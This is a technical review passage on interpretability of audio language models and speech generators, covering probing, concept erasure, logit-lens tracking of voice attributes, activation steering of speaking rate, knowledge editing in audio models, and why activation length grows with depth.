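Erasure gives stronger evidence than a probe because the rest of the model has to run without the erased information. If the answers change, something in the erased dimensions mattered. Unchanged answers mean that the model either didn't need the information or had another copy of it. Erasing 159 random dimensions didn't cause the collapse, so the collapse depends on which dimensions are erased.

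However, losing the spoken words can't be the only cause of the collapse, because guessing would still be right about half the time. A score of 0% suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers at all. Billa applied the erasure both while the model processed the audio and while it wrote its answer, so the erasure may have removed directions that the model needs for writing any word. The experiment therefore supports a dependence on text-like directions, but it can't separate understanding the speech from producing the answer. It also can't show which layer matters, because Billa changed nine together.

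The results for the voice are harder to interpret. A probe can still recover the sound's energy at the last layer of both models (R² of 0.83 in Ultravox and 0.86 in Qwen2-Audio) and, less accurately, its pitch (0.31 and 0.48). Yet erasing pitch and energy lowers Ultravox's emotion accuracy by only 3.1 points, which Billa takes as a sign that the model hardly uses them. Random erasure lowers it by 21.9 points, so this task is sensitive to almost any disturbance. In Qwen2-Audio, erasing pitch and energy also made the text harder to decode, so the erasure affected more than the voice.

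### How long the voice stays readable

The logit lens can also follow properties of the voice if the prompt asks about them. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) gave three audio language models a recording and a prompt that ended "The speaker's gender is", then read the activation at the word "is" after every layer. It did the same for the language spoken, the speaker's emotion and the animal making a sound, with 500 recordings for each. A layer's score is the share of recordings for which the correct label is more probable than the other labels.

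*AudioLens* summarises where a model settles on an attribute by calculating a critical layer, the average layer number weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds 1.2 times chance. With two labels, chance is 50%, so the threshold is 60%. If only layers 20 and 30 exceed it, with scores of 70% and 90%, their weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and the critical layer is (0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 30) / 0.4 = 27.5. In Qwen2-Audio's 32-layer backbone, the critical layer is 24.4 for gender, 28.2 for animals, 28.6 for language and 29.9 for emotion.

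Attributes with an earlier critical layer tended to have higher accuracy, but in the two Qwen models the correlation was significant only after the researchers excluded gender. They also found that scores rose with depth when the final answer was right, and peaked and then fell when it was wrong. Part of this contrast follows from the definition, because the correct label can't be ahead at the last layer when the answer is wrong. The more useful finding is that the correct label was often ahead at earlier layers in these cases.

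Some of that earlier information is still usable. DeSTA2, another of the three models, names animals with an average accuracy of only 18.7%. The researchers looked at the questions it got wrong and found the layer where the correct label was most often ahead. They multiplied that layer's activation by 1.25 and added it to the activation five layers deeper. This raised accuracy by about three percentage points, a relative gain of 16.3%. Using randomly chosen layers worked less well.

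In another test, blocking the final position from attending to the audio lowered scores in most cases. The model doesn't store enough about the speaker at the word "gender", so it has to read the audio again when it answers. An edit to the audio positions would therefore need to come before the layers where the final position reads them.

When tone and wording agree in a recording, we can't tell which one a model relies on. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses 77,559 generated recordings, including many in which the two conflict, such as "I appreciate that" in an angry voice. The researchers made them with a speech generator that copied the tone from recordings of actors. In a check of 150 clips, the majority of listeners chose the intended emotion for 65%, so some of the labels are debatable.

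The researchers asked each model for the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words. Qwen2-Audio identified the emotion correctly in 36% of recordings, the sentiment in 67%, and both in 21%. When a happy voice spoke negative words, the model almost never got both right.

Linear probes identified the emotion in the voice much more accurately than the model's own answers did. On activations averaged over positions, a probe for five emotions reached 72.5% at Qwen2-Audio's first layer, 66.7% at layer 17 and 58.7% at layer 32 (chance is about 20%). At the same layers, accuracy for the sentiment of the words was 74.8%, 86.3% and 80.9%. Emotion accuracy fell less in Kimi-Audio, an open model from Moonshot AI, and in NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, where it was still about 67% at the last layer of both models.

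Fine-tuning on these recordings raised the accuracy of Qwen2-Audio's answers about the voice from 36% to 78%, while the accuracy of the probe at its last layer rose from 59% to 75%. Because the answers improved much more than the probe, much of the improvement probably came from using information the model already had, although probes alone can't confirm this.

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap. It used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, such as whispered, happy or confused, and tested each probe on a speaker it had not seen in training. Probe accuracy stayed at 78–80% through the whole backbone of Qwen2-Audio, but fell from 81% to 74% in Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer model that can also reply in speech. When asked to describe the tone, however, Qwen2-Audio was right only 19.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni.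 Qwen2-Audio was thus much worse at naming the style, even though the style was easier to read from its final layers. For whispering, it was right 1% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 94%.

### A map with a boundary at layer 7

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the sharpest division between voice and words. It studies Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, whose backbones both have 28 layers, numbered here from 0 to 27. The work was motivated by safety, because a model that responds only to the words would give a child who asks how to fix a broken lamp the same instructions it would give an adult.

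They first trained linear probes to predict age, gender and emotion from activations averaged over the audio positions. Accuracy was high and fairly stable in layers 0–6, dropped at layer 7 and eventually fell almost to chance. They therefore called layers 0–6 the paralinguistic layers.

Three tests located what they call semantic understanding in layers 7–14. In the first, a probe identified the intent of spoken commands. Its accuracy was low up to layer 6, jumped at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. The second compared commands that differ by little more than one word, such as turning a bathroom light on or off. For each layer, the researchers calculated

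Δ = mean similarity within an intent − mean similarity between opposite intents

using cosine similarity. If recordings of the same command average 0.95 and recordings of opposite commands average 0.90, Δ is 0.05. A larger Δ means that the layer separates the intents better. Δ jumped at layer 7 and stayed high until layer 14.

The third test put a statement of age before each question, such as "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old". Activations for the child and adult versions began to diverge at layer 7 and were furthest apart around layer 14. When the age was present only in the voice, activations for child and adult recordings instead became more similar from layer 7 to layer 14. These layers can represent the speaker's age and its relevance to the question, but apparently only if the words mention the age. In the deepest layers, from about layer 21, the logit lens increasingly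 gave the first token of the answer.

The researchers then tested their map by fine-tuning the model. They generated 4,500 questions whose best answer depends on the speaker's age, gender or emotion, but whose wording doesn't reveal that trait. Each question had two recordings in contrasting synthetic voices, and GPT-4.1 wrote the target answers. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on chosen backbone layers and kept the speech encoder fixed.

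GPT-4.1 also judged the results. An answer suited to the speaker scored 1, a general one 0 and one suited to the wrong kind of speaker −1. A model that treats everyone as an adult therefore averages about 0 on age. These are the average scores:

| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-Omni: age | Qwen2.5-Omni: gender | Qwen2.5-Omni: emotion | Kimi-Audio: age | Kimi-Audio: gender | Kimi-Audio: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
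| None | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| 0–27 (all) | 0.915 | 0.955 | 0.393 | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.623 |
| 0–14 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 0.460 | 0.915 | 0.970 | 0.623 |
| 0–6 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.460 |
| 7–14 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.310 |
| 15–22 | 0.750 | 0.770 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| 15–27 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
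| 20–27 | 0.575 | 0.590 | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.045 | −0.240 |

The difference between early and late layers is large. In Kimi-Audio, training the seven layers 0–6 gives a score of 0.920 on age, while training the thirteen layers 15–27 gives 0.025, so the number of trained layers can't explain the gap. Training layers 0–14 has a much smaller advantage over training all layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it gives nine more suitable answers out of 400 on age, and training all layers is slightly better on gender. Yang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

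The fine-tuning results don't confirm a boundary at layer 7 either. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training only layers 0–6 works about as well as training only layers 7–14. Both work better than training later layers, but we would also expect that if voice information faded gradually, or if a change to an early layer had more later layers to act on.

During training, the full method adds small classifiers at layer 14 that must predict the relevant attribute and its value. This raised Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion score from 0.460 to 0.503 and left Kimi-Audio's almost unchanged. On 70 risky questions in children's voices, the share of suitable answers rose from 7% to 97% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4% to 99% in Kimi-Audio. General helpfulness fell by about one point from the original models' scores of 73 and 77.

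The method worked less well on speech from two other generators. The share of answers suited to the speaker's gender fell from 96.5% to 90–92% in Qwen2.5-Omni and to 68.5–75% in Kimi-Audio.

### Why the maps differ

Three of these studies probed overlapping models, which makes it possible to compare their results directly.

| Study | Model | Property | Start of the backbone | End of the backbone |
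|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koduru and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Seven speaking styles | 78–80% | 78–80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Five emotions | 72.5% | 58.7% |
| Koduru and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | Seven speaking styles | About 81% | About 74% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | Age, gender, emotion | High until layer 6 | Near chance |
| Chen and colleagues | Kimi-Audio | Five emotions | 76.3% | 67.5% |
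| Yang and colleagues | Kimi-Audio | Age, gender, emotion | High until layer 6 | Near chance |

Differences between the models explain part of the variation. With the same probes and recordings, emotion accuracy falls by 14 points in Qwen2-Audio and by 9 in Kimi-Audio. But these differences can't explain the largest disagreement, because the near-chance results and the 67–74% results come from the same two models. A difference in averaging over positions can't explain it in Qwen2.5-Omni, because both studies averaged over the audio. A difference in the property probed can't fully explain it in Kimi-Audio, because both studies probed emotion in synthetic speech.

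The most likely cause is the amount of data used to train the probes. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 recordings per label, so the age probe had about 200 in all. Each Kimi-Audio activation has 3,584 numbers. With so many numbers and so few recordings, a classifier can fit accidental patterns in its training data and then fail on new recordings. Chen and colleagues trained on 65,534 recordings. A voice signal that weakens relative to the rest of the activation could remain readable with that much data but appear lost with a few hundred examples.

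The fine-tuning results also show that Qwen2.5-Omni retains information about the speaker's age despite the near-chance readings. Training only layers 20–27 raised its age score from 0.010 to 0.575. Layers 0–19 kept their original weights, so the activations entering layer 20 must still have differed between child and adult speakers. The same training failed for age in Kimi-Audio and for emotion in both models. In those cases, the information may be weaker, or the remaining layers may be too few to use it.

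The results also depend on the task. Koduru and colleagues compared speaking styles over the same sentences, and some of the styles, such as whispering and laughing, are acoustically extreme. Chen and colleagues deliberately used speech whose emotion conflicts with its wording. The first task is easier for a probe, which may be why information about the voice hardly fades in Qwen2-Audio in that study.

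The position of the probe partly explains why *AudioLens* finds emotion so late. Chen and colleagues repeated their probes on the last position alone. At Qwen2-Audio's first layer, emotion accuracy was 24.6% there and 72.5% for the average over positions, so the emotion was already present in the audio but had not yet reached the last position. By layer 9 the two figures were nearly equal, at 69.3% and 71.6%, so attention had carried the information to the last position. *AudioLens* also reads a late position, but it counts emotion as found only when the correct label leads as an output word, which happens around layer 30.

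The studies agree more about words. Sentiment is easiest to read at layer 17 of 32 in Qwen2-Audio and layer 14 of 28 in Kimi-Audio. Both are at a relative depth of about 0.5, in the upper part of the range that Yang and colleagues call semantic. The sudden jump they report at layer 7 is less certain, because Chen and colleagues could already read sentiment in Kimi-Audio with 86.3% accuracy after the seventh layer, which is layer 6 when counting from zero and falls on the paralinguistic side of the boundary.

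## Can a property be changed at every layer where it can be read?

A property usually can't be changed at every layer where it can be read. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) found that a probe can tell slow speech from fast speech at almost every layer of three speech generators, but steering changes the speaking rate only near the middle layers. Speed suits this test because software can change it while leaving the rest of a recording nearly intact, which isn't true of emotion or age.

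### One recording at three speeds

WSOLA, a classical audio algorithm, changes the tempo of a recording by cutting it into short overlapping pieces and laying them closer together or further apart, which leaves pitch and timbre almost the same. Verdini and colleagues applied it to 500 audiobook clips from 39 speakers, making a faster version of each clip (1.4 to 2.0 times the original speed) and a slower one (0.55 to 0.8 times). All three versions of a clip, including the original, have the same words, speaker and mood, so the average difference between them should reflect little except tempo.

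Each clip then went through each generator by teacher forcing, which means that the model receives the tokens of the real recording one after another instead of its own predictions. This gave 20,000 to 32,000 activations per speed and model. With μ₋, μ₀ and μ₊ as the mean activations for slow, neutral and fast speech, the study defines an axis, a coordinate and a unit:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

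s(h) = (h − μ₀) · v

Δ = ½ (mean of s over fast speech − mean of s over slow speech)

The axis v has length 1, and s(h) measures how far an activation h lies from the neutral mean along v. Δ is half the distance between the slow and fast means. Suppose the means are (0, 1) for slow, (1.5, 2) for neutral and (4, 1) for fast. Then v = (1, 0), Δ = 2, and the slow and fast means have coordinates of −1.5 and 2.5. A user sets the speed with a number k, which corresponds to the coordinate kΔ. In this example, k = −2 gives −4, well beyond the slow mean at −1.5.

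The researchers also derived a direction from ordinary recordings sorted by syllable rate, without artificial stretching. It changed speed too, but much more weakly (in Qwen3-TTS, Δ was 0.31, compared with 1.85 for the stretched clips), probably because the slow and fast groups contained different sentences. Directions derived from instructions to speak fast or slowly often changed pitch and mood as well. Since the direction from natural recordings also changes speed, artefacts of the stretching are unlikely to explain the steering, although they may make slow and fast clips easier for a probe to tell apart.

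### Readable throughout, steerable in the middle

For the causal sweep, Verdini and colleagues edited one layer at a time and generated speech in ten voices at k = +2 and k = −2. They measured each layer's control over speed as the difference in words per second between the two settings. A probe at the same layer separated slow from fast speech and was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fast example above a random slow one.

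The probe's AUC was close to its maximum of 1 at all depths in all three systems. The difference in speed produced by steering was near zero in the early layers, largest around the middle, and small again towards the output. Steering worked best at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen3-TTS, layer 18 of 36 in MOSS-TTS, and layer 14 of 24 in the language model of CosyVoice2, which passes its tokens to a separate flow-matching network. The effect of steering varied by about a factor of ten across layers while the probe score barely changed, so the score could not have been used to choose where to steer.

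A probe's accuracy doesn't show where to intervene if it is equally high at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example from outside speech. In Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, although the causal effect centred on layer 5. A probe restricted to a single direction narrowed the search to layers 0–15 but didn't single out layer 5.

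Probes are sometimes misleading about where to steer, even when their accuracy varies between layers. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered the emotion of written answers from three models that accept text, sound and images. At each layer they scaled the steering vector to a fixed share of the activation's length, so differences in activation size can't explain the result.

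| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Relative depth, probe | Relative depth, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Wang and colleagues express depth as the layer number, counted from 0, divided by the highest layer number. Their headline result, that steering in the right zone is 26 times as strong as at the probe's best layer, compares an edit at four layers with an edit at one. When each edit used one layer, the probability of joy in Qwen2.5-Omni's answers rose by 0.15 at layer 18 (the 95% interval just includes zero) and by 0.02 at layer 27, where a random direction did equally well. The best layers for steering and probing also disagree less in this model than the gap between 18 and 27 suggests, because the probe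 had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20. Choosing the first layer where accuracy levels off would have found the best steering layer.

The layers where a property is easiest to read are sometimes, but not always, good places to change it. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) steered three speech recognisers by moving speakers' representations from a group with more errors towards a group with fewer. For speaker sex in Whisper medium, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the reduction in errors was 0.004. For age in HuBERT Large it was 0.64, and the best layer for probing (13) was next to the best layer for steering (12).

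### Adding an offset or setting a target

Finding the right layer isn't enough, because an edit can still break the speech. Verdini and colleagues compared two ways of applying the same axis at the same layer. Ordinary steering adds a fixed offset at every step:

h' = h + kΔv

Because v has length 1, this changes the coordinate from s(h) to s(h) + kΔ. Clamping instead sets the coordinate to kΔ, whatever it was before. If we write the edit as h' = h + βv, the new coordinate is s(h) + β. Setting this equal to kΔ gives β = kΔ − s(h), and hence

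h' = h + (kΔ − s(h))v

The difference between adding and clamping matters in an autoregressive generator because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each new token keeps 80% of the previous token's coordinate, and kΔ is 2. Starting from neutral speech, both rules take the first token to 2. The second token starts at 1.6, and adding takes it to 3.6, while clamping adds only 0.4 to return it to 2. With continued addition, the coordinate approaches 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10, five times the intended value, and it would grow without limit if the model kept the whole coordinate. Real generators are less regular, but the measured speech behaves similarly. On one very long sentence, Qwen3-TTS kept speeding up under addition at k = +2, whereas with clamping it reached a faster pace within a few words and held it.

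The rules differ most when the target is very slow speech. The table shows results at k = −2. Qwen3-TTS produced one 17-word sentence in 50 voices, and each of the other models produced it in 20. Naturalness is measured with UTMOS, an automatic score from 1 to 5, and "never ended" is the share of outputs that ran to the length limit.

| System | Rule | Words per second | WER | Naturalness | Speaker similarity | Never ended |
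|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | None | 3.54 | 6.6% | 3.39 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 92% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 2.76 | 0.52 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | None | 3.48 | 13.5% | 3.12 | 0.84 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | Adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 2.13 | 0.53 | 25% |
| MOSS-TTS | Clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 2.93 | 0.79 | 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | None | 3.44 | 7.3% | 3.52 | 0.81 | 0% |
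| CosyVoice2 | Adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 2.98 | 0.73 | 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | Clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 3.26 | 0.81 | 0% |

Clamping is clearly better here, but it makes Qwen3-TTS's voice less like the speaker it should copy and more than doubles CosyVoice2's error rate.

The choice between clamping and adding matters less at more ordinary speeds. With k tuned to make speech 25% slower or faster, both rules kept WER below 1% in Qwen3-TTS. But clamping garbled fast speech in CosyVoice2, where its WER was 17.6% at 1.23 times normal speed. Adding had a WER of 4.1%, though it never got beyond 1.16 times. The higher speed can't be the whole reason for the difference, because speeding up the finished audio to 1.25 times gave a WER of only 0.7%. Clamping also removes the coordinate's natural variation from token to token, which adding preserves. That might explain the errors in CosyVoice2, but the study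 doesn't test it.

The same settings worked on Seed-TTS-Eval, a public test with 1,088 sentences and 666 voices. A requested speed of 0.75 came out between 0.68 and 0.77, and a requested 1.25 between 1.21 and 1.33. But CosyVoice2 again failed on fast clamped speech, with a WER of 17.6% compared with 2.4% without steering. In a listening test on Qwen3-TTS, 36 people compared clamped speech with time-stretched speech of the same tempo. They preferred the clamped version in 48.2% of 800 comparisons and the stretched one in 40.8%, a small difference that was significant only when slow and fast speech were pooled.

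It is unclear how far the method extends beyond speed. Verdini and colleagues point out that no equivalent transformation isolates pitch, timbre or emotion, so contrast sets for these properties would be less clean. The study covers only English, and the method sets one speed for a whole utterance and needs separate calibration for each model and rule. It is also unclear whether a curved path through the activations would work better than a straight axis.

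### Facts can be edited where tracing doesn't find them

The speaking-rate sweep suggests that a property can be controlled only at certain layers. But research on editing weights suggests that edits can work at many layers, whether or not the model normally stores the information there.

The main evidence comes from causal tracing in text models. This method takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", adds noise to the name so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", and then restores the original activations at a few layers. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 with the clean prompt and 0.001 with the noisy one. If restoring one group of layers raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%. A large effect means those layers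 carry information about the fact.

In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the strength of a layer's tracing effect for a fact barely predicted how well editing that layer changed the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts using ROME, which changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

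ROME's average success rate was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at that layer more than differences among the others. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, even if only some of them do. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing helped most with the last task, which closely resembles tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

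An edit that works at a layer may not show that the model keeps the property there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by editing truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a text model with 1,024 attention heads. With simple steering vectors, editing 16 heads chosen by a probe worked much better than editing 16 random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets did about as well. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five of these were each enough to match fine-tuning the whole model. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

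The speaking-rate sweep used only one kind of vector, the difference between two means, and found that it changed speed in a narrow range of layers. A trained edit might change speed at layers where that vector does nothing. The steerable range therefore depends on the method as well as the layer, and the sweep doesn't prove that early layers can't control speed.

### Editing what an audio language model knows

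*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies tracing and editing to Qwen2-Audio. The researchers turned written facts into spoken prompts, such as "Metropolitan France's capital", and used word timings to add noise only to the frames containing the subject. Restoring nine neighbouring layers at a time had strong effects in encoder layers 25–31 and in later parts of the language backbone.

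Their single-layer edit changes a weight matrix W so that the input k, the activation for the subject, produces a new output v*. The change is

R = v* − Wk

ΔW = R kᵀ (k kᵀ + λI)⁻¹

which simplifies to R kᵀ / (‖k‖² + λ), where λ is a small number that limits the size of the edit. Applied to k itself, the change adds almost exactly R. Applied to another input k₂, it adds R multiplied by (k · k₂) / (‖k‖² + λ). An input at right angles to k is unaffected, but one that resembles k moves towards the new answer too. An edit meant for one fact can therefore alter similar facts.

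Chung and colleagues average three scores, which measure whether the new answer beats the old one, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether related facts stay intact. The unedited model scores 29.1. Editing one encoder layer raises this to 71.4, editing one backbone layer to 64.1, and editing one of each to 77.6. The new answer beats the old one about equally often with encoder and backbone edits, so encoder edits score higher because they hold up better under rewording and disturb related facts less.

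The study concludes that tracing is a useful guide to where to edit. Its comparison of layers doesn't support this very well:

| Where the edit acts | Layers, strongest tracing effect first | Editing scores in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, first word of the subject | 29, 28, 27 | 71.7, 73.3, 73.3 |
| Encoder, last word of the subject | 29, 28, 27 | 71.1, 70.8, 68.5 |
| Backbone, first word of the subject | 2, 1, 7 | 51.8, 32.3, 51.5 |
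| Backbone, last word of the subject | 12, 10, 8 | 56.5, 57.6, 63.9 |

Only the second row follows the expected order, and the last row reverses it. The comparison also includes no layers with weak tracing effects, so we can't tell whether an arbitrary layer would have worked just as well, as it usually would in GPT-J.

Other edits change what a model hears rather than a fact about the world. Yang, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, for example, edited models so that they would take the sound of a frog for that of a dog. There is no sweep over layers, but the study compares fine-tuning the last backbone layer with fine-tuning the connector, or projector. Both reached at least 99.5% success on the edited recordings. They differed in what else changed:

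| Model | Part trained | Edit carries over to similar inputs | Other audio answers unchanged | Text answers unchanged | Related facts updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Last layer | 98.8% | 64.9% | 82.7% | 18.8% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Connector | 86.1% | 68.1% | 100% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Last layer | 99.9% | 67.4% | 75.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Connector | 81.8% | 90.5% | 100% | 49.9% |
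| Audio Flamingo 3 | Last layer | 93.3% | 87.7% | 97.0% | 31.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Connector | 76.1% | 90.2% | 100% | 49.5% |

Changing only the connector can't affect answers to text-only inputs, because text never passes through it. The last column is more informative because it shows whether a change carries over to related questions. For example, a model that now identifies the sound as a dog should also change its answer about what the animal eats. Random guessing would score 27.5%. After a change to the last layer, the model answers "dog" but still mostly answers related questions as if the animal were a frog.

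UnKE, another method in the same comparison, edits layer 15 of DeSTA2.5-Audio and layer 20 of the other two models, so later layers can use the edit in reasoning. Yet it updates related facts no more often than last-layer training does in DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and only slightly more often in Qwen2-Audio. This counts against the idea that an edit only has to come early enough for later layers to use it. The advantage may lie in changing the audio before it enters the backbone, or in the training method.

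### Why a readable layer can resist an edit

Four explanations are possible when a property is easy to read at a layer but hard to change there. They predict different results, especially if we run a probe on the layers above the edit.

| Explanation | Edit in an early layer | Edit in a late layer | Probe on the layers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the information | No effect | No effect | Still shows the change |
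| Other copies restore it | No effect | May work | Returns to the original reading |
| Too few later layers remain | Works | No effect | Shows the change |
| The edit leaves the usual range | Damages the output | Damages the output | Shows the change |

Early edits may fail to change speaking rate because the model doesn't use the rate information at those layers, or because it has copies of that information elsewhere. A shortage of later layers can't be the reason, since early edits have the most layers above them. Verdini and colleagues don't report probes above the edited layer, so their sweep can't distinguish between unused information and copies. Copies are plausible in voice cloning because the edit applies only to the token being generated, so later layers could still read the original tempo from the reference recording. Editing the reference positions as well would test this.

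Bourrel and colleagues ran probes above the edit in speech recognisers, and found that later layers undid the change in one model and preserved it in another. In wav2vec 2.0 Large, they shifted the representations of male speakers towards those of female speakers at layer 4. The share of these speakers that a probe at the next layer classified as female rose from 8.1% to 99.9%. By the last layer it was 40.6%, compared with 39.7% without the edit, so the layers in between had almost completely undone the change. Word error rate (WER) rose by 0.12 points. In Whisper medium, a similar shift raised the share from 5.5% to 99.9%, and it was still 96.5% at the last encoder layer. WER fell by only 0.24 points, so recognition barely depended on the change.

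These cases need careful interpretation because the recognisers output transcripts. A transcript can stay the same after an edit to the speaker's sex because the network ignores the edit, or because sex has little to do with which words the network gets wrong. Speaking rate is a better test in this respect because it is both the property edited and the property measured in the output.

Text models show the same kind of recovery. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer along a probe's direction changed the probe's reading at that layer, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the output stayed the same. Steering a range of layers did change the output. The study attributes the disappearance to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides evidence that a probe can read information the model doesn't use.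 It split a probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder. Some features affected only the probe's reading, while a smaller set shared by the probe and the model also affected behaviour.

Too few later layers is a better explanation for failures near the output. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow emotion words through Qwen2.5-Omni. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth among possible next tokens. At layer 23 it jumped into the top two. Steering worked best a few layers earlier and had almost no effect from layer 25, which fits the idea that the model had already settled on its words. The researchers turned this into a formula:

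effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

θ is the accuracy needed before steering works, and τ is the number of later layers steering needs. The formula predicts a peak at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which matches the measured peak, and at layer 16 in Phi-4-Multimodal, where the measured peak is layer 15. But the researchers fitted both thresholds separately to each model, and τ came out as 0 in one and 14 in the other, so the close match is weak evidence for the formula. In MiniCPM-o, the formula predicts layer 10, but the measured peak is layer 19. This mismatch is also hard to interpret, because steering four layers at once had no clear effect on joy in that model, and its single-layer peak may be mostly noise.

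Weight edits can work even at late layers. In *SAKE*, training the last layer changed the answer almost every time, presumably because training can target the output words directly. ROME probably failed at the last layer of GPT-J because it changes the activation at the subject's last token, and after the final layer no attention step remains to carry that change to the position that predicts the answer. The number of later layers an edit needs therefore depends on the kind of edit and where in the sequence it acts.

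The evidence on range is the most direct, because the comparison of adding and clamping holds the layer, the axis and k constant. In Qwen3-TTS, switching from adding to clamping cut WER from 86.1% to 8.6% at the slow extreme, so an edit at a good layer can fail because it accumulates. Restoring the activation to its original length after each edit made little difference, so the damage doesn't come just from activations growing too large. CosyVoice2's garbled fast speech also shows that keeping one coordinate at its target doesn't keep the rest of the activation in a range the model can handle. The range explanation fits the early layers poorly, because edits there reportedly left speed unchanged rather than breaking the speech, but the sweep reports no error rates, so damage can't be ruled out.

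## Why does the same push do different things at different depths?

Adding a vector of fixed length changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one, and in most models activations get longer with depth. A sweep across layers at one strength can therefore single out a layer even if the model responds equally well at every layer. Some differences between layers remain after correcting for length, so depth also has an effect of its own. To separate the two effects, readers need the activation length at each layer along with the sweep results.

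### Why activations get longer

In most current language models, each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) describes this for Qwen2.5, a family of text models from Alibaba. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block:

ĥ = h + attention(norm(h))

h_next = ĥ + feedforward(norm(ĥ))

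Here norm divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. A stream of length 100 and a stream of length 10 that point the same way therefore give the next block the same input. Nothing in these equations shrinks the stored sum. (Some older designs normalise the sum itself after every block, which prevents this growth.)

*Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation length grew exponentially with depth in every text model it tested. It attributes this to the outputs of successive layers adding up, but that is only part of the explanation, because later blocks must also add longer vectors. If each of 30 blocks added a vector of length 1, the stream's length could grow by at most 30, or by about 5.5 if the vectors pointed in unrelated directions. A short vector added at a late block would have little effect, because normalisation would shrink it along with the rest of the long stream.

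Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, measured the growth in audio language models. They presented the same questions as speech and as text, and took the median length of the activations entering each block. In LLaMA-Omni, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, this length rose from about 5 at block 8 to 40–45 at the last block. After normalisation, it stayed at about 20–35 beyond the first few blocks. The last-block length for speech was much greater in two other models, at 170–180 in Qwen2-Audio and 535–553 in MiniCPM-o. A vector of length 50 would therefore be longer than a typical activation at the last block of LLaMA-Omni, but less than a tenth as long as one at the last block of MiniCPM-o.

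Position matters as well as depth. Qwen2-Audio's activation vectors for a spoken question were 0.75 to 45 times as long as those for the same question in writing, depending on the block. After normalisation, their lengths differed by at most 25%.

Activations don't always grow with depth, though. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports a text model whose activations shrank in length near the end of the stack, from 410.8 at layer 27 to 285.2.

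### The same vector at two depths

Suppose we add a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 10. The stream turns by 45 degrees, because the tangent of the angle is 10/10. If the stream has length 100, the tangent is 10/100 and the stream turns by about 6 degrees.

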